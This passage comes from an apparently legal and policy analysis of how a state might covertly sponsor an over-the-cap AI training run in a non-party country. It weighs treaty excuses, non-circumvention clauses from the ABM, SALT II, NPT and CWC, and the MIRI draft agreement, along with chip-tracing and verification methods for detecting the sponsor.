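Hungary's other excuses failed too. Article 61(2) barred its argument that the joint project had become impossible, because Hungary had not done most of its own share of the work. Hungary also cited the end of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The court did not think these changes radically transformed Hungary's obligations, and said the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen.

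On this reasoning, B could defeat a plea of necessity by proving that A had paid for a substantial part of C's project. How much counts as substantial is uncertain. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, foreign investors brought claims over its emergency measures. One tribunal found in 2005 that government policy had contributed substantially to the crisis, but another decided in 2006 that the investors had not proved this. A would have little reason to plead necessity if a less demanding excuse were available.

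### Whether "supreme interests" clauses escape these rules

A supreme-interests clause is one such excuse, because A would be using a right that the agreement gives it. A would not need Article 62 or a plea of necessity, so their limits would not directly apply.

A must still act in good faith. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the ICJ held that this duty applies even where a treaty lets a state judge its own essential interests. France had refused to share a criminal file. The court accepted that France had acted in good faith but found that it had wrongly failed to give Djibouti its reasons. If A told B that C's project was an outside event when A had secretly arranged it, B would have a strong argument that A had acted in bad faith. But no international court appears to have struck down a withdrawal from an arms treaty on this ground, and the dispute over North Korea's withdrawal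 never reached one.

A trade case points the other way. In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Central Asia. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security during an "emergency in international relations". Russia had done much to create this emergency by annexing Crimea and by backing separatists in eastern Ukraine while denying it. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled for Russia. The panel examined whether there was an emergency and whether Russia was invoking it in good faith, but held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency.

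The case concerned trucks and trains, not a limit on weapons, and the panel's reasoning does not bind other courts. The panel also did not have to consider a deceived complainant, because Ukraine knew who was backing the separatists. But the panel did rule for a state that had helped create the danger it cited, and A's lawyers would use that ruling.

### Russia's suspension of New START

On 21 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped carrying out parts of it. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It let either side withdraw to protect its supreme interests but had no clause for suspension. According to Matthew Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box* (2025), Russia relied partly on Article 62, which covers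 changed circumstances, to justify the suspension.

Suspending the treaty let Russia avoid the notice period for withdrawal and choose which parts to keep. Russia said it would respect the caps but refused inspections and stopped giving most of the required information. It also accused the United States of exceeding the caps by not properly converting 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to conventional use.

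The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said Russia was still bound by the treaty. In response, it stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly data, most notifications and missile-test measurements, and it barred Russian inspectors from its territory. It described these steps as proportionate and reversible countermeasures, and Johnson considers them arguably legal. It kept publishing its total numbers but said it could no longer verify that Russia was within the warhead limit.

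Article 62(2)(b) was a serious obstacle for Russia. The hostility Russia complained of came largely from its invasion of Ukraine, which breached the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, an obligation Russia owed to the United States as well as to Ukraine. Russia blamed Western policy for the hostility, and no court settled the dispute. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the only extension it allowed. If A had only made a secret investment, B could not point to a breach comparable to Russia's invasion.

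### How far a response may go

A's fourth claim is the weakest if A still pays for the project, because A could stop the payments, so training its own model isn't the only way to address the danger. If the company no longer needs the money, A might have a better case, but it would have to explain why it did not first tell B what it had done and work with B to contain the project.

A state also has to return to compliance when an emergency ends. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in New Zealand. France later agreed to keep two of them on a remote Pacific island for three years, then took both home early. Arbitrators accepted in 1990 that one had needed urgent medical treatment, but held that France broke the agreement by not sending him back afterwards. They rejected France's reasons for removing the other, which were that she was pregnant and her father was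 dying. If this rule applied to A, A would have to stop training above the cap once C's project closed. It is less clear whether A would also have to delete the finished model.

B must also respond proportionately. After Hungary broke its treaty with Czechoslovakia, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own side. The ICJ held that this response was disproportionate.

### Acts by a state's AI agents

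A might say that an AI agent made the payments and that no official ordered them. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. If their acts do not count as the state's, a government could escape responsibility by delegating to software. *Treaty-Following AI* examines this gap and proposes that states deploy agents designed to refuse orders that would break a chosen treaty.

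In explaining its articles, the Commission said that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", and some lawyers conclude that an AI agent's acts can't qualify. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that some human action is enough, and that people usually deploy, configure and instruct the agent. It argues that an agent can count as part of the state because the agent depends completely on the state's computing resources, or as acting under the state's effective control because officials can switch the agent off. It opposes giving agents international legal personality, partly because this would make the responsibility of the states that deploy them less clear.

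The argument from control is open to doubt. Officials who can switch off an agent have not necessarily directed what it did, and in *Nicaragua* the ICJ asked whether the state controlled particular operations. A simpler argument applies when an intelligence service runs the agent. The service is using the agent as a tool for its official work, so A should not be able to disown the result because the agent exceeded its instructions, just as it could not if an officer had done so. No international court has yet decided this question, so the parties to an AI agreement would do well to settle it in the text.

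If the company in C runs the agents, the legal question is the older one of whether A directed the company. If a private firm in A runs them without government involvement, their acts do not count as A's. A may still have a duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory from being used to cause serious harm to other states, and most governments that have taken a position accept that this duty applies online. To hold A responsible for breaching it, B would have to show that A failed to take those steps and that a large training run in C is the kind of harm the duty covers.

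## Clauses that forbid evasion through other states and companies

B's case against A would be much simpler if their agreement forbade A to work through others. A non-circumvention clause can make paying a foreign company a breach, which it normally is not. States have written such clauses since at least 1919, when Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germans from training foreign forces. It is hard to draft a clause that covers a secret sponsor without also covering every ally, investor and university that deals with foreigners.

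Each wording can be tried on five things that A might do:

1. A gives an ally the designs for a forbidden weapon, or the code and data for a forbidden model.
2. A pays for a forbidden project in C, which has not joined.
3. A company in A does the forbidden work through a subsidiary in C.
4. A's customs officers look away while smugglers take restricted parts or chips to C.
5. A's agents persuade C to start a project that will look threatening, so that A can cite it.

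### The ban on transfers in the ABM Treaty

In Article IX of the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory" the missile defences that the treaty limited, or their components (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). An agreed statement extended the ban to blueprints and technical descriptions made specifically for building such systems.

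Article IX therefore prohibited giving designs to an ally. It did not prohibit funding, so either power could have paid a third country to develop missile defences from that country's own designs. It also did not prohibit encouraging a country to develop them, or require the two governments to stop private smugglers.

The ban on transfers also depended on what the treaty limited. In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that the treaty allowed development and testing of defences based on technology invented after 1972. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, called this a misreading that would destroy the treaty. If the administration had been right, the ban would presumably not have covered transfers of these newer defences either. An AI clause that bans the transfer of models trained with more than 10^24 operations would have a similar weakness, because better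 methods could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

The United States said during the ABM talks that Article IX set no precedent for offensive weapons. It sold missiles to Britain and kept nuclear weapons in several allied countries, so a ban on transferring offensive weapons would have restricted it far more than Article IX did.

### The dispute over SALT II

Soviet negotiators wanted SALT II, the next treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, to ban transfers. The issue was so contentious that a Ford administration paper, *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* (Ford Presidential Library), proposed postponing it and deleting the draft articles on transfer and circumvention.

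The two sides eventually compromised on Article XII of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project). Each party promised not to circumvent the treaty's provisions "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Presidents Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty on 18 June 1979.

American allies feared that this clause would stop them from getting cruise missiles, which are pilotless, jet-powered weapons. In the foreword to Huisken's study of cruise missiles in SALT II, Robert O'Neill notes that nobody could reliably determine the missiles' range or warhead type by inspecting them or monitoring their tests. A protocol to the treaty also barred both powers from deploying land- or sea-based cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres. A 600-kilometre range was too short to reach Soviet territory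 from Western Europe, as Papers Past's *Some misgivings in Europe* reported in May 1979. The protocol was due to expire at the end of 1981, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), defense secretary Harold Brown told NATO ministers in December 1977 that the United States had not promised to withhold cruise missile technology, and secretary of state Cyrus Vance assured them that the limits on cruise missiles would end with the protocol. Many Europeans doubted that the limits would end, since negotiators often extend temporary ones. The Soviet government reportedly held that giving allies cruise missiles, or even blueprints for them, would circumvent the treaty.

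Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator who opposed the treaty, wrote in January 1979 that the clause appeared to ban significant transfers of weapons limited by the treaty, but that its effect on components and technology was unclear. He described the clause as a promise not to circumvent the treaty's purposes, whereas the signed text says "provisions". That change helped the American case, because a weapon can undermine a treaty's purpose without evading any particular article.

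In June 1979, the United States told NATO that it interpreted the clause as spelling out a duty that comes with any treaty, adding nothing to the specific limits. It said cooperation with allies could continue and that it would consider, case by case, requests for weapons that the treaty capped. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, wanted the Senate to record a similar view when approving the treaty, according to Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus*.

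In December 1979 NATO decided to put 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe. They began to arrive in late 1983. In January 1984 the Soviet government listed them among alleged American violations, arguing that they circumvented SALT II.

The Soviet complaint had some military logic, since a missile that could hit Soviet territory from West Germany served some of the same purposes as a long-range missile in North Dakota. But SALT II counted land-based ballistic missiles only if they could fly more than 5,500 kilometres, and the Pershing II could not. The protocol's limit on cruise missiles would have expired almost two years before the first deployment. The treaty's own status was also doubtful, because the Senate never approved it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* explains that an unratified treaty only obliged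 each side not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until that side made clear it would not join.

No court ruled on the charge, and a 1987 treaty eliminated both types of missile. *Beyond Parity*, a history of Europe and the SALT talks, attributes the negotiations on medium-range weapons to the allies' growing influence over American arms control.

NATO had announced its decision, and American crews operated the missiles, so this did not involve a hidden proxy. A clause against evasion through other states still gave the Soviet Union a legal argument against an open alliance. If A and B adopted the same wording, they could expect similar disputes over a joint laboratory or a data centre on an ally's territory.

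### How START protected existing alliances

START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, used narrower language than SALT II and left out its phrase "in any other manner". The parties agreed not to transfer the long-range weapons that the treaties limited, base them abroad, or take on conflicting obligations. Both treaties exempted patterns of cooperation with other states that existed at signature, which protected Britain's supply of American Trident missiles for its submarines.

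Moscow had known about the British arrangement for decades, so the exemption contained little that was new to it. An exemption for existing AI cooperation would be riskier, because A could sign a vague research partnership with C a month before the agreement and later describe its payments as established cooperation. To prevent this, A and B could name each exempt arrangement and state how much money and computing it involves.

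### "Assist, encourage or induce"

Under Article I of the 1968 NPT, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. They also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them, even one that never joined the treaty.

The ban on assistance does not cover help for another recognised nuclear power, so the United States can share warhead designs with Britain. The ban also binds only the nuclear-weapon states, so a non-nuclear party that encouraged its neighbour to build a bomb would not breach Article I.

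This article could also have disrupted NATO, because the United States kept nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to drop in a war. The United States argued that it would keep control of the bombs unless the allies decided to go to war, and that the treaty would then no longer apply. It showed this interpretation to the Soviet Union before the treaty was signed, and the Soviets did not object. Settling the question early avoided an argument like the one over SALT II, though critics of the arrangement still dispute the interpretation.

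A smuggling case exposed another weakness in 2003, when Western authorities intercepted a ship taking parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. A Malaysian company had made the parts for a network led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, and said it had not known what they were for. Malaysia's government had not transferred anything. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to outlaw private efforts to acquire such weapons.

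The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the broadest wording of these treaties. Under Article I, each party promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids parties to do. "Anyone" includes companies, armed groups and non-parties. B would therefore only have to show that A helped C do something forbidden to parties, even if C had broken no promise.

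Article VII of the convention also covers private conduct. It requires each party to ban the forbidden activities on its territory and to extend its criminal law to citizens who carry them out abroad. An engineer from A who worked on a weapon in C would be committing a crime under A's law. But the duty to legislate for conduct abroad covers only individuals, not a company that investors from A have registered in C.

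Similar wording has worried military allies. The landmine convention of 1997 also forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what it bans. Canada and Australia declared that merely taking part in operations with a non-party that used mines would not count as assistance. The text of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions itself permits joint operations with non-parties.

If A and B adapted each clause to AI, with a model trained above the cap in place of the weapon, it would probably cover the following:

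| What A does | ABM Treaty, Article IX | SALT II, Article XII | START clauses | NPT, Article I | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives designs to an ally | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes, unless the ally may already have the capability | Yes |
| Pays for a project in C | No | Probably | No | Yes, if it helps C's government | Yes |
| Lets a company use a foreign subsidiary | No, unless A transfers or deploys something | Only if A is using the company to evade the limit | No, unless A transfers or bases something abroad | Only if A transfers something or helps C's government | Only if A assists or encourages it |
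| Tolerates smuggling | No | Only if A means to evade the limit | No | Doubtful | Doubtful, though Article VII requires A to act |
| Encourages C to pose a threat | No | Arguable | No | Yes, if C's government seeks the capability | Yes, if C does something forbidden to a party |

The words "encourage or induce" cover A's agents when they urge C to train a dangerous model. Under SALT II's wording, B could argue that A was circumventing the cap by creating a reason to exceed it, but A would reply that it had used an exception as the agreement allowed. If the agreement forbids encouragement, that reply fails, because A broke its promise when it urged C to exceed the cap, whatever exception it later used.

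Even so, C can alarm B without doing anything forbidden, much as Japan alarmed the Western naval powers in 1938 by refusing to answer questions. If A persuaded C to buy many chips and announce an ambitious plan, but C trained nothing above the cap, A would not have encouraged a forbidden act. B would also struggle to prove what A's agents said, since a conversation leaves less evidence than a payment.

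### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, has proposed an AI treaty that deals with some of these problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until this can be done safely, which may take decades. Scher and colleagues fear that such an AI would cause human extinction. They concede that governments are not yet willing to sign and describe their numerical limits as best guesses.

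The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

Parties would also have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

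The ban starts at the same level as the hypothetical cap that A and B share. By the draft's figures, C's training run of 5 × 10^24 operations is about as large as that of gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. C's company could therefore pose a problem under the agreement using existing methods.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. The technical body's director could make urgent changes to training limits and research rules, but these would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Scher and colleagues argue that the two countries' cooperation is indispensable and that a small council can act quickly. However, a council member that sponsors a proxy could block a lasting change that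 would cover that proxy. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority.

### What Article I would cover

Article I of the draft forbids parties from developing or seeking to develop superintelligence "by any means". That could include working through a company in C, but A would say it only wanted a slightly better model. Article II helps B by presuming that unauthorised development in violation of the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A could respond that the limits bind only parties, so the company in C has not violated them. B would then have to argue that a training run anywhere in the world can exceed the limits.

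Article I also forbids parties to "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. B could cite the word "permit" if A's officials knowingly let smugglers take chips to C. Other articles require parties to track new chips and, by default, to refuse sales to non-parties.

A party must also assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-parties. If B had persuaded suppliers to stop selling chips to C, A would impede that effort by secretly helping C replace those chips. But if B had not yet done anything about C, A could argue that there was nothing to impede.

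Scher and colleagues call their Article I stronger than the NPT's because it adds a commitment to support, or at least not obstruct, efforts to prevent superintelligence anywhere. They think refraining from assisting, encouraging or inducing others is not enough. But Article I does not repeat the NPT's ban on encouragement, so B would have to infer one from more general words.

### Research split among three jurisdictions

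Article VIII(4) forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research". Its examples include paying for research, hosting it, teaching it, and providing controlled chips.

The commentary applies this to a company in state A that employs someone in state B to operate chips in state C. If all three states are parties, Scher and colleagues intend A to answer for the funding and supervision, B for the employee's work, and C for hosting the chips. A could not excuse itself by saying that the computing took place elsewhere. If C has not joined, it has no duty to stop the hosting, but A and B must still answer for their own parts.

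The text is less clear about private companies than the commentary suggests. Article VIII(3) requires each party to stop entities in its jurisdiction from conducting prohibited research. Article VIII(4) bans assistance by "Parties", meaning states, and does not expressly require them to stop private assistance. If a private investor in A paid for research in C without government involvement, A could argue that neither paragraph applied. Subsidiaries raise the same uncertainty, because the draft's definitions do not say whether a foreign company with owners in A is within A's jurisdiction.

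A second gap matters more for the running example. Article VIII(4) covers research that the technical body has classified as prohibited, such as certain work on better training methods or more efficient chips. A large training run that uses well-known methods may not count as research. Article IV bans large runs by parties and by entities in their jurisdictions, but A could still pay for one in C.

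| What A does | Article I | Article VIII(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives designs to an ally | Yes, if this materially advances superintelligence | Yes, if they contain prohibited research |
| Pays for a project in C | Arguable | Yes for prohibited research, but not clearly for a training run |
| Lets a company use a foreign subsidiary | Depends on what A's jurisdiction includes | Only if A itself assists or encourages prohibited research |
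| Tolerates smuggling | Probably | Doubtful, because it bans providing chips but not failing to stop others |
| Encourages C to pose a threat | Only by implication | Yes, if the threat comes from prohibited research |

Article IV might still make A's silence a breach. It requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to report the run to the technical body and halt it. Read literally, this could apply to a run in C that A knows about because A is paying for it. But the rule appears among those for training in a party's own jurisdiction, and a government usually cannot halt a run in another country, so A could reasonably argue that the rule does not apply.

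The drafters could close most of this gap by borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IV could forbid parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone, anywhere, to carry out a training run that the parties themselves may not conduct under the agreement. It could also require them to stop companies and investors in their jurisdiction from doing so. These rules would cover A's fund and agents, but not a bluff by C that involved no forbidden training.

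A ban this broad could also cover a professor whose former student works for C's company, or a programmer whose free software the company uses. Limiting it to people who know about the forbidden run would protect them, but would give investors in A a reason not to ask what C's company does with their money.

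## Tracing AI chips, rented computing and models to a hidden sponsor

A ban on paying for foreign projects deters State A only if State B can find out who paid. State A could work through State C by sending it chips through third countries, renting computing there, funding a company there, or taking a copy of a finished model. Chinese companies have reportedly used versions of all four methods to get technology that the US government or American developers tried to withhold.

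These cases show which routes exist and how investigators trace them, but they did not breach a treaty, because the chip controls are American law and China never agreed to them. The published accounts also do not establish that the Chinese government directed the smuggling.

### Chips resold through third countries

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The project in C needs 1,000 chips, about 0.15 per cent of the median estimate, so B could know a lot about smuggling in general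 and still miss that shipment.

Trade records can also point to diverted chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for counting goods in transit, so the gap is only a lead. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chips. A sudden rise in C's share would give B a reason to look more closely.

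Journalists and prosecutors have found individual deals. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a *Financial Times* report that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. The newspaper based this on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, including a senior vice president of the American server maker Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that two of the men had a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). An FBI official said the men had staged fake equipment to pass inventory audits. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says it is cooperating.

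By December there were at least five such prosecutions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes relabelled goods, transit points in Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate. It also reports that the United States will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered firms.

US export rules have also changed, so a shipment that counted as smuggling in 2025 might now get a licence. Since January 2026 the United States has considered chip sales to China case by case, up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit up to a million chips.

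A treaty could make chips easier to trace by requiring a register. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to list all its chips in clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies can make such chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors.

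A register could help identify a sponsor as well as a smuggler. If B obtained the serial number of a chip in C, it could look up the last declared owner. If that owner was in A, A would have to explain how the chip left. The Super Micro allegations suggest that inspectors should test the hardware rather than just count boxes.

Location checks could help between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A late reply proves little, because the network may be slow. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, and it does not reveal who is using the chip.

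### Computing rented abroad

Renting computing power leaves the chips where the register lists them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a 2024 Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. US rules at the time generally allowed this because they covered shipping chips, not using them remotely. The tenders are good evidence of demand, but they would not reveal a secret project, because it would not advertise for suppliers.

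More recently, CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A chip, its owner and its user may therefore all be in different countries.

For tracing rented computing, the most useful records are the cloud provider's customer records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing without a "know your customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks. A provider can notice a large training run without inspecting the customer's model. C's run would use 1,000 chips for 145 days, or about 3.5 million chip-hours, which the provider would have to bill to someone.

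At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, the bill would be about $8.7 million. An intelligence service could easily afford that, and the payment might not stand out in a large provider's accounts. The provider therefore needs to know who ultimately owns the customer as well as who signed the contract.

Under the version of the MIRI draft at If Anyone Builds It, non-parties could still rent chips in party states, where inspectors would monitor the chips, and the parties could ban such rentals if necessary. Neither the monitoring nor a ban would cover a provider in C that rents out its own chips.

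### Subsidiaries and funded projects

Most public evidence on hidden ownership concerns companies that buy chips. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through a front company, Janford Realtor. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that sellers allegedly received wire transfers from China, and that one seller got $2 million from the front company. A wire transfer can show which country a payment came from without showing whether a company, a broker or an official was behind it. There seems to be no public case of a government secretly paying for a foreign company's large training run.

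B needs to know who controls each company and how much computation the whole group has used. If an agreement counts each company separately, a group can exceed the limit in total by splitting the work among subsidiaries that each stay under it. The parties could instead count all the computation that went into a model, whichever affiliate performed it. The computation used for separate models should be added together only if a developer combines them or uses one as the starting point for another, so inspectors would need to know how the models are related.

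A developer might also spread a single training run over many small sites. The MIRI draft already forbade this, but in April 2026 MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledged that the ban would have been hard to enforce, because the registration rule counted only computing power and the owner of a site below the threshold could deny that it belonged to a network. The author reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well such a network could train a model.

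MIRI then extended the registration rule to any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site and might report what they saw.

The simulator extrapolates to sizes that nobody has tried, and MIRI announced the result before publishing the full study. A run as small as C's would also involve fewer sites and fewer potential informers. But C's company doesn't have to register anything, so it doesn't need to hide its chips this way. The memory rule mainly makes it harder for A to cheat at home.

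### Copied and supplied models

A trained model is a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A chip register would not reveal that A had received a copy. A developer can also train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, without having the other model's weights.

The public evidence is weakest here. Dodge and Hochberg write that the Chinese company DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained a model on the outputs of Western models, although their developers prohibited this. They give no source, and they disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing the claim. They do cite reports that customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI nominally ended access there.

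Inspectors could compare a model's weights with those of a suspected original to establish where the model came from. A copy given a little further training usually stays much closer to the original than a model trained from scratch. Comparing the models' answers is less reliable, because developers train on much of the same public text and unrelated models can give similar answers.

Inspectors could also ask for a model's history. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a developer to submit its code and data before any training run above 10^22 operations, and to supply copies of the model during training on request. If inspectors knew that A was running a powerful model with no such history, A would have to explain where the model came from. This check could expose a capability that A had a proxy hold and later copied, but it would not expose a sponsor that only wants a provocation,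 because that sponsor never has to copy the proxy's model.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking that the declared uses of large computing clusters are what their operators claim, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
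|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected logs of their work | States may not trust the chips' suppliers, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors rerun parts of the declared work | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
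| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other states can't easily check the findings |

A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress, but that the last three could provide some assurance sooner. These judgments are based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and have not been formally peer reviewed.

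The layers would be much less helpful in C. Baker and colleagues designed them for thousands of chips running for several months, but C's company uses 1,000. The chip features, taps and sensors also require a cooperative operator or a government that can compel one. B would have to rely on its own intelligence and on people willing to talk. Even full access to the data centre would reveal little about who was paying, because it would mainly show what the chips had done.

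### People, satellites and inspectors in the MIRI draft

Article IX of the MIRI draft would let the United States and China interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and believe that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. The field is so small that B might notice if ten specialists left A's laboratories and joined a company in C. They might have moved just for better pay, but B would have a lead that did not depend on tracing the money.

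Article X covers intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. Parties may use national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted signals, and they promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The draft encourages, but does not require, parties to help detect dangerous AI work in countries that have not joined.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They call it "unclear" whether the services could find one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The cluster in C is therefore about the size at which they stop being confident.

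Under the draft, parties may not dismiss, prosecute or threaten whistleblowers who report violations in good faith, and must offer them and their families asylum. Contracts that forbid such reports are void. By contrast, in the *Weltbühne* trial, Germany's highest court imprisoned an editor for revealing breaches of the Treaty of Versailles.

The most useful witness against A might be an accountant at its investment fund. The draft protects people who report treaty violations or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and A could argue that a payment to a company in C is neither. If the agreement expressly forbade such payments, the accountant would clearly be reporting a violation. An engineer in C would have less protection, because C never promised to protect people who make such reports.

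A party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approves, the host must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors could visit any one party's territory at most 20 times a year. None of this obliges C to admit anyone. In A, the best evidence may be in a bank or an investment office, and neither is likely to count as a suspected site of dangerous AI activity.

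### Whether a suspected state can block an inspection

The MIRI draft would let a suspected Executive Council member block an inspection of its own territory, because the Council must approve each inspection by consensus and nothing excludes a member from decisions about itself. A suspected state can also object to individual inspectors. A smaller party without a Council seat could not block the decision, so the inspection rule is weakest against the states with the most computing power.

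MIRI lists random inspections by Council members among the ways to catch a secret network, but Article X of the draft allows challenge inspections only when there is credible information and the Council agrees. Inspectors have continuous access to declared data centres without a vote each time, so the problem is limited to the undeclared sites that challenge inspections are meant for.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled these inspections, reverses the burden by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so the same rule would leave a two-member council with no voters. If B could decide alone, it could send inspectors into A's most sensitive laboratories on weak evidence. A larger council or a neutral panel for this one decision would be safer.

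A refusal can at least count against the state that makes it. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make it a breach in itself. This would work better if the agreement listed acceptable reasons for refusal, since an honest A might also refuse to protect military secrets. Governments may also hesitate to use even a strong right to inspect. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997.

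### Finding a project does not prove sponsorship

Suppose B has found the data centre in C and believes, before looking into its finances, that there is a 10 per cent chance that A's government is secretly sponsoring it. B's investigators then find a trail of payments leading to A. Assume they would find such a trail in 60 per cent of sponsored projects and in 5 per cent of unsponsored ones, where the money came from ordinary investors or customers. In 1,000 projects like this one, the numbers would be:

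| | Projects | Projects with a payment trail |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by A | 100 | 60 |
| Not sponsored by A | 900 | 45 |

Of the 105 projects with a trail, 60 are sponsored, so the chance that A is the sponsor is 60/105, or about 57 per cent. The same calculation as a formula is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

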